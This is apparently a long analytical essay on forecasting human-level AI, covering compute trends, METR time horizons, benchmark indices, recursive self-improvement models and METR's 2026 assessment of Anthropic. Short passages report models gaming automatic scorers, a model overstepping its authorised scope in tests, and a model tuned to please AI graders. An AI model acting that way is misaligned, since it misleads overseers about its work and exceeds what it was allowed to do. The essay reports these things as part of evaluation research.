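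Catching up is probably easier than leading, since a latecomer can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. The 60-fold yearly efficiency gain may therefore not apply to the leading companies. Astral Codex Ten adds that measured progress depends heavily on the task, because researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks. The choice of estimate greatly affects the date. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms add a threefold gain, developers would reach the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP in about seven years, or in less than three and a half if algorithms add a 60-fold gain.

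Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put faster algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and concluded that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040 (*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn, 2022). He also argued that the original model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed numbers. That seems right, since Cotra's model gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

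### Whether the growth can last to 2030

Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year without far more chips, electricity and money. Epoch AI's 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be physically feasible by the end of the decade. The tightest limits were the supply of advanced chips and electric power, of which such a run would need gigawatts. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fivefold annual growth would reach that size in 3.7 years, around the middle of 2030, so the recent pace looks only just possible until about then.

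Companies have so far been willing to pay for more computing power. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. Sarma and colleagues caution against treating such spending as independent evidence that AGI is near. The companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear that a competitor will reach AGI first.

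Others expect the growth to slow sooner. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that compute growth will likely start to slow in about four years, around 2029. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Ord argues that each further improvement in AI will cost more than the last, which could slow progress even if companies keep building data centres at the present rate. Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers. It began as a tiny share of training, so developers could expand it many times over at little extra cost. Once it makes up half the cost of training, expanding it another tenfold makes the total more than five times larger. Developers have also improved results by letting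 models compute for longer before they answer, but this adds a cost every time the model is used. Better algorithms could offset these rising costs, and Ord's argument gives less reason to expect algorithms to stop improving.

A slowdown would matter most if the requirement is high. Suppose developers reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and the true requirement is 10³⁵. They would reach it in about 2038 if fivefold annual growth somehow continued, but in about 2062 if growth fell to 1.5 times a year, unless better algorithms closed the gap first. Forecasters who agree about everything up to 2030 can therefore give dates that are decades apart.

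### What the amount of computation leaves out

The brain may also be the wrong benchmark. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 update noted that a brain cannot double its training data without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. A machine has no such limit, so a network much smaller than a brain might match it by training on more data. Another commenter replied that evolution had already done much of the brain's training before birth, which would make the true computing requirement larger. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters have assumed the link between brain-sized computation and AGI without demonstrating it.

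Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he expected new methods to make calculations about the old ones irrelevant. He thought 2050 was too late a date, since researchers would look for a faster route if the existing one was going to take that long. His conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. New methods have not made the calculations irrelevant so far, and Astral Codex Ten argues that progress has mostly continued along the lines Cotra measured.

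Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but still defended the report. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes it as a tool for informing forecasts, not a complete forecast. Another of his defences, published on Cold Takes, is titled *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which fairly describes what the method can do. If even an extremely wasteful imitation of evolution would become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that human-level AI will take longer than that. This reasoning still depends on growth continuing for long enough, and it gives little help in choosing between 2030 and 2050.

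A total of FLOP also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Cotra acknowledged this problem when she explained why her framework was of little help in predicting near-term progress. If a model had the computing power of a mouse's brain, she asked, "How good at coding would a mouse be" if people had bred it for that over millennia? Some newer forecasts are therefore based on observed performance. The AI Futures Project still estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, but it bases that estimate on the length of the coding tasks that existing systems can complete.

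## Extending measured trends in reasoning and work

Another way to predict when AI will reach human level is to measure what models can do, plot the results over several years and extend the line. Few benchmarks last long enough for this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models usually reach saturation, scoring so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a person needs to do them.

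### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and posts its current results and method on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The easiest are small pieces of a developer's work that take a person between one and thirty seconds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the hardest, which is to write software that matches payments arriving in different currencies and time zones without processing any twice. The full specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took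 nearly 24 hours on average to complete the task.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

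Next, METR connects the AI model to software that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. The analysts then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that in this case falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If t is the time a person needs, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives a success probability of one half when t equals h. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits the curve against the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

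A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

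### From minutes to a working month

The table lists METR's results for some leading models. The o1 figure is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
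| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These values depend on which tasks are used. GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite, and it rose by more than an hour when METR enlarged the suite in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

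When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. On 20 November it released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, but he calculated this from an internal Anthropic index, not from timed tasks.

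To extend the trend, a forecaster needs a starting point and a doubling time. A working month of about 167 hours is 13.9 times the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so reaching it from there would take 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9).

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's models since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 2026 estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute | 15 months | May 2027 |
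| 207 days | roughly METR's original trend, from 2019 to early 2025 | 26 months | April 2028 |

The starting point is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With four-month doublings, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month in October 2027 if the true value were 5 hours, and would have reached them in July 2026 if it were 66. David Rein of METR has insisted that METR means its warnings about extreme noise in these results literally.

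Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 is therefore less impressive than it looks. But difficulty does rise steadily beyond 30 minutes, so this doesn't account for the later growth from o1 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon grew 18-fold, doubling about every three and a half months.

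The exponential shape is an assumption, though METR tested it. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. A curve that later levels off would look the same in its early stages, so the data can't rule one out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on growth of about tenfold a year, predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Ord makes a similar argument about rising costs.

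At least one recent extrapolation turned out far too slow. The project *Think Fast* measured a different horizon, for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solves nearly all of the tasks.

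### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to get a long trend out of benchmarks that saturate. It combines the scores of many models on many benchmarks by assuming that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−s(C − D)])

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can therefore have a place on the same scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that GPT-5 would score 150.

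GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the rate of growth as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from its own version of the index. (METR has separately estimated that progress at Anthropic now runs very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).)

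In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agrees well with the direct estimates but is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

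A gain of 14 points a year doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing at a constant rate. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale that measures ability in equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. An index can rank models quite well without showing whether progress is speeding up. This seems right, and it applies to time horizons too. But to forecast when models will pass a fixed score, it is enough that the line has been straight on the chosen scale and stays straight.

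AI models have recently gone from failing nearly all of some benchmarks to solving nearly all of them in little more than a year. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best models solved about 10% of them at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, with 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

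The two scores are for different problem sets, because Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. This change can explain only a small part of the rise. Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems, and it would still have scored 84% on a set of 50 if it had failed all seven additional problems.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In ARC-AGI-2, the system gets a few coloured grids before and after a change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The best systems scored in the single digits when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

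ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds, all of which people can solve. The best AI score that month was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the test to the model and manages its record of earlier steps. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features, so the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the score comparable with earlier results. The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months reflects both better models and a different harness.

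Still, 62.7% is a very large jump. The foundation's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called it a "meaningful step change". The foundation did not claim that Astra is AGI, and its caution has good precedent. Language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, according to Second Thoughts, but were still useless for most tasks.

### From a high score to "better than people"

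An employer would not keep an engineer whose work failed half the time, so the 50% bar is too low for a claim to have surpassed people. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is only about 4 hours, by Naam's account. A 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours fit the logistic formula with k = 1. On that curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 47 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under 10 minutes. (This is rough, because 16 hours is a lower bound and METR says that it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.)

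METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, and it expects stricter horizons to do the same. If so, requiring a higher success rate only delays when AI reaches a given horizon. Going from 10 minutes to 16 hours takes about 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

People also fail at long tasks, so a fairer measure may be the task length at which a model's success rate drops below theirs. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds that, by this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's human testers. However, METR has acknowledged that it didn't give those testers strong incentives. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5 falls behind them on tasks longer than 36 minutes. This adjustment moves the post's estimate of when models would match people only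 from early to late 2026.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people. This could make every horizon too long, but it would affect the trend less. If the testers took twice as long as better ones would have, every horizon is twice what it should be, and correcting for this would shift the trend later by one doubling, or about four months. The trend would be more distorted if the testers were slow mainly on the longest tasks, where recent models' horizons lie.

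Those are also the tasks METR has fewest of. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests. This is a serious problem when comparing two neighbouring models but a much smaller one for the trend as a whole, because even the low end of the range for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is more than 80 times GPT-4's horizon.

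METR can't easily solve the problem by writing longer tasks, because each one takes skilled people days of work. METR (2026) used five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a contest in training a small language model efficiently. Five hard tasks can be informative about a model, but they are too few for a reliable curve.

A model may satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the work, so some runs scored as successes are not real ones. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores where necessary. This is a reasonable defence against crude cheating, but it depends on reviewers noticing the cheating. OpenAI tested whether models overstep their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without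 production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a worse reputation among some users. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

Benchmarks also have flaws. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found test questions from widely used benchmarks in models' training data. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

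These flaws push scores in opposite directions. A model scores too high if it has seen the answers, and too low if its right answers to faulty questions are marked wrong. Some of these errors have hidden progress, so they don't show that it is an illusion. Tests that developers can't see are the best protection against memorised answers, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the questions for its verified scores semi-private.

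The hardest objection to answer is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

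METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It argues that performance on such tasks can still improve at the same rate from a lower level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, from different starting levels, in other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. This only partly answers the concern about messier tasks, because a benchmark in any of these fields still needs some agreed measure of success.

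Models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, which developers can compute for a proof or a program but not for the choice of a research direction that may take a year to produce results.

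### Real research and office work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed estimates of how often agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without human help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR estimated that a model from early 2026 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 16 hours or more. In OpenAI's own work, however, agents still succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours in October. Their success rate also varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for launching the training and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The OpenAI figures are the company's estimates about its own products, and iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may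 have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

At 80% success, Naam finds a much larger gap. Agents at Google reach that level on tasks of about 9 minutes. The figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after he raises it to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about research work.

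Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for that would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long. If horizons in real work double every four months, progress in real work is about eight months behind the benchmarks, or under two years behind without the correction for expertise.

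Naam doubts that time horizons grow so fast, because he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The figures in the table support the forecasts better. In October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at these lower success rates the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

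Both findings can be true. In October, halving the length of a task raised success by only 11 percentage points, from 35% to 46%, so a task has to be very short before success reaches 80%. Many failures presumably come from missing context or vague instructions and have little to do with length. Better models may be slow to remove such failures, in which case forecasts should put reliable work later than work that succeeds half the time.

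Results on office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. This is one small organisation's standard, and models could improve a lot without meeting it, but the people who set it know what the work requires. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, which may be one reason it fell short.

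Agents can be very useful well before they are reliable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if a researcher can quickly spot the failures. But the result then depends partly on the researcher's judgement, so the agent's usefulness is not evidence that it could do the job alone.

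## What happens if AI speeds up AI research

An AI agent that needs a supervisor can still speed up the supervisor's work. If that work is building the next agent, the next agent arrives sooner, and if it is also better, it can take over more of the work. This is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, which AI companies now call recursive self-improvement. It is a large part of why some forecasters have shortened their forecasts from decades to years.

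Suppose that human-level AI is twenty years of research away at today's pace. If the pace doubled every year, developers would reach it in just under four years, because the fourth year alone would bring more than eleven years of progress at today's pace. But the pace might not keep doubling, depending on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining research problems get harder.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

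Economists have a simple growth model for ordinary research that also fits this case. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much ability developers get from a given number of chips, and let E be the amount of research effort. The yearly growth rate of S is then

g = c × Eᵃ / Sᵇ

The constant c only sets the units. The number a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if a is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by about 1.4. The number b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

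While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to S, because better software means more or abler AI researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of E gives

g = c × Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

If a is larger than b, each improvement raises the growth rate, so the next improvement comes sooner. If a is smaller than b, the software still gets better, but more and more slowly. The table assumes that b is 0.5 and that S takes 12 months to double the first time.

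| Value of a | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 20.2 months |

When a is 1, the doublings shorten so fast that, under the formula, infinitely many of them would fit into 41 months. Something the formula leaves out, such as a limit on how efficient software can be, would have to stop the growth before then. The formula can't be used to predict how far AI would get by that point.

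A shortage of computing power limits the speedup. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, and ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips can't run ten times as many experiments. If a project takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of waiting for results, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the speed. Better researchers could partly get round this by choosing more informative experiments, a skill that forecasters call research taste.

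Nobody knows how fast AI research would progress if there were far more AI researchers than the available chips could support. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* says that progress "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". It gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. It also forecasts a shortage of computing power around 2028, which could slow progress more than these estimates allow for.

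### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has made one of the most detailed forecasts of when this loop could happen. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and research soon afterwards, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

Their later forecasting model has three main milestones. The first is an automated coder, which a company has when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder would speed up research a good deal, but people would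 still have to choose many of the experiments until the company had a SAR.

To forecast when the automated coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute that would take. The first version based this estimate on METR's time horizons, which made it shaky because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lowered his requirement from three years to one year at 80% success because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

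Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The authors prefer it because they are less unsure what uplift an automated coder would provide. In their simplest version, AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. The waiting time is

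months = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift from an automated coder and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. AI's contribution then had to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That put the automated coder in May 2028.

Today's uplift is hard to measure. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while METR's experiment with software developers gave 1.04 to 1.2. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the forecast date is autumn 2027 if the starting uplift is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

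METR doesn't trust its own low figures. METR (2026) explains that more and more developers refused to join the experiment because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Anthropic's employees, however, probably overestimate the help they get. If they always exaggerate to the same degree, the doubling time is still right, but their exaggeration may well grow with their enthusiasm as the tool spreads.

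The forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons were close, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the three forecasts did not all depend on the same few models improving at the same time.

### How the group's dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, first moved their forecasts for an automated coder well past the date it gives. Kokotajlo later reversed most of his delay, and Lifland reversed less than half of his. The table shows the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance that an automated coder would have arrived.

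| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change in April mainly to METR's results. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to four. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, some of whom kept predicting automated research even sooner.

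The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Even under that assumption, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His colleague Brendan Halstead shares his model and talks with him constantly, but their 50% dates were two years apart, with Halstead's in January 2029.

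The group also compares *AI 2027* with actual events. In April it estimated that real progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. The scenario allows about two years to reach an automated coder. At 65% of that pace, it would take about three years, until 2028. The group is judging its own work, but the scenario has been much more accurate than most people expected in 2025, even though it runs somewhat too fast.

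### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the speed of AI research mostly from public models and companies' own statements. Then METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data that METR staff examined from 12 August to 29 October. The data included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

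METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

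The unreleased models affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

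The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on how progress is measured. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used effective compute rather than index points, and progress may not speed up by the same amount on both measures.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the old pace, so AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

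This 80% is much harder to check than the 1.9. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about it, according to a German version of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

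Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and there are some reasons to trust it. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also criticised Anthropic before, concluding in May that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026).

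### What AI contributes to the research

Most of the help still comes from AI that assists people. METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models.

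The company also said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that, if so, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that code is still as concise, and each line as useful, as before. This is a big assumption, since an agent can easily write fifty lines where a person would have written ten. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

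Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, those who used the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

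The gap between 12 and 1.7 affects the value of a in the growth model. In recent years, training compute and better algorithms have contributed roughly equally to effective compute. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be about 2.4 times as fast for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If researchers get 12 times as much done, then a is only about 0.35 (ln 2.4 / ln 12), which suggests that something else, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments, is limiting progress. If they get only three times as much done, a is about 0.8.

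With b at 0.5, as in the table of doublings, the loop would fade in the first case and accelerate in the second. So the more Anthropic's staff exaggerate their productivity, the stronger the case for an intelligence explosion. This calculation is very rough, and nobody knows the true value of b, but it shows that a doubled pace alone isn't enough to tell whether the loop will keep accelerating.

METR looked directly for obstacles and saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further AI progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

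### Forecasts after the assessment

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the contributors expect a SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's forecast moved much earlier in less than three months. In August, his 50% date for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, was January 2030.

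The authors used several methods to date the SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | 2027 |
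| AI Futures Model, adjusted to METR's findings | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from one company. The date from Davidson's model also holds only if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips, which is the point in dispute.

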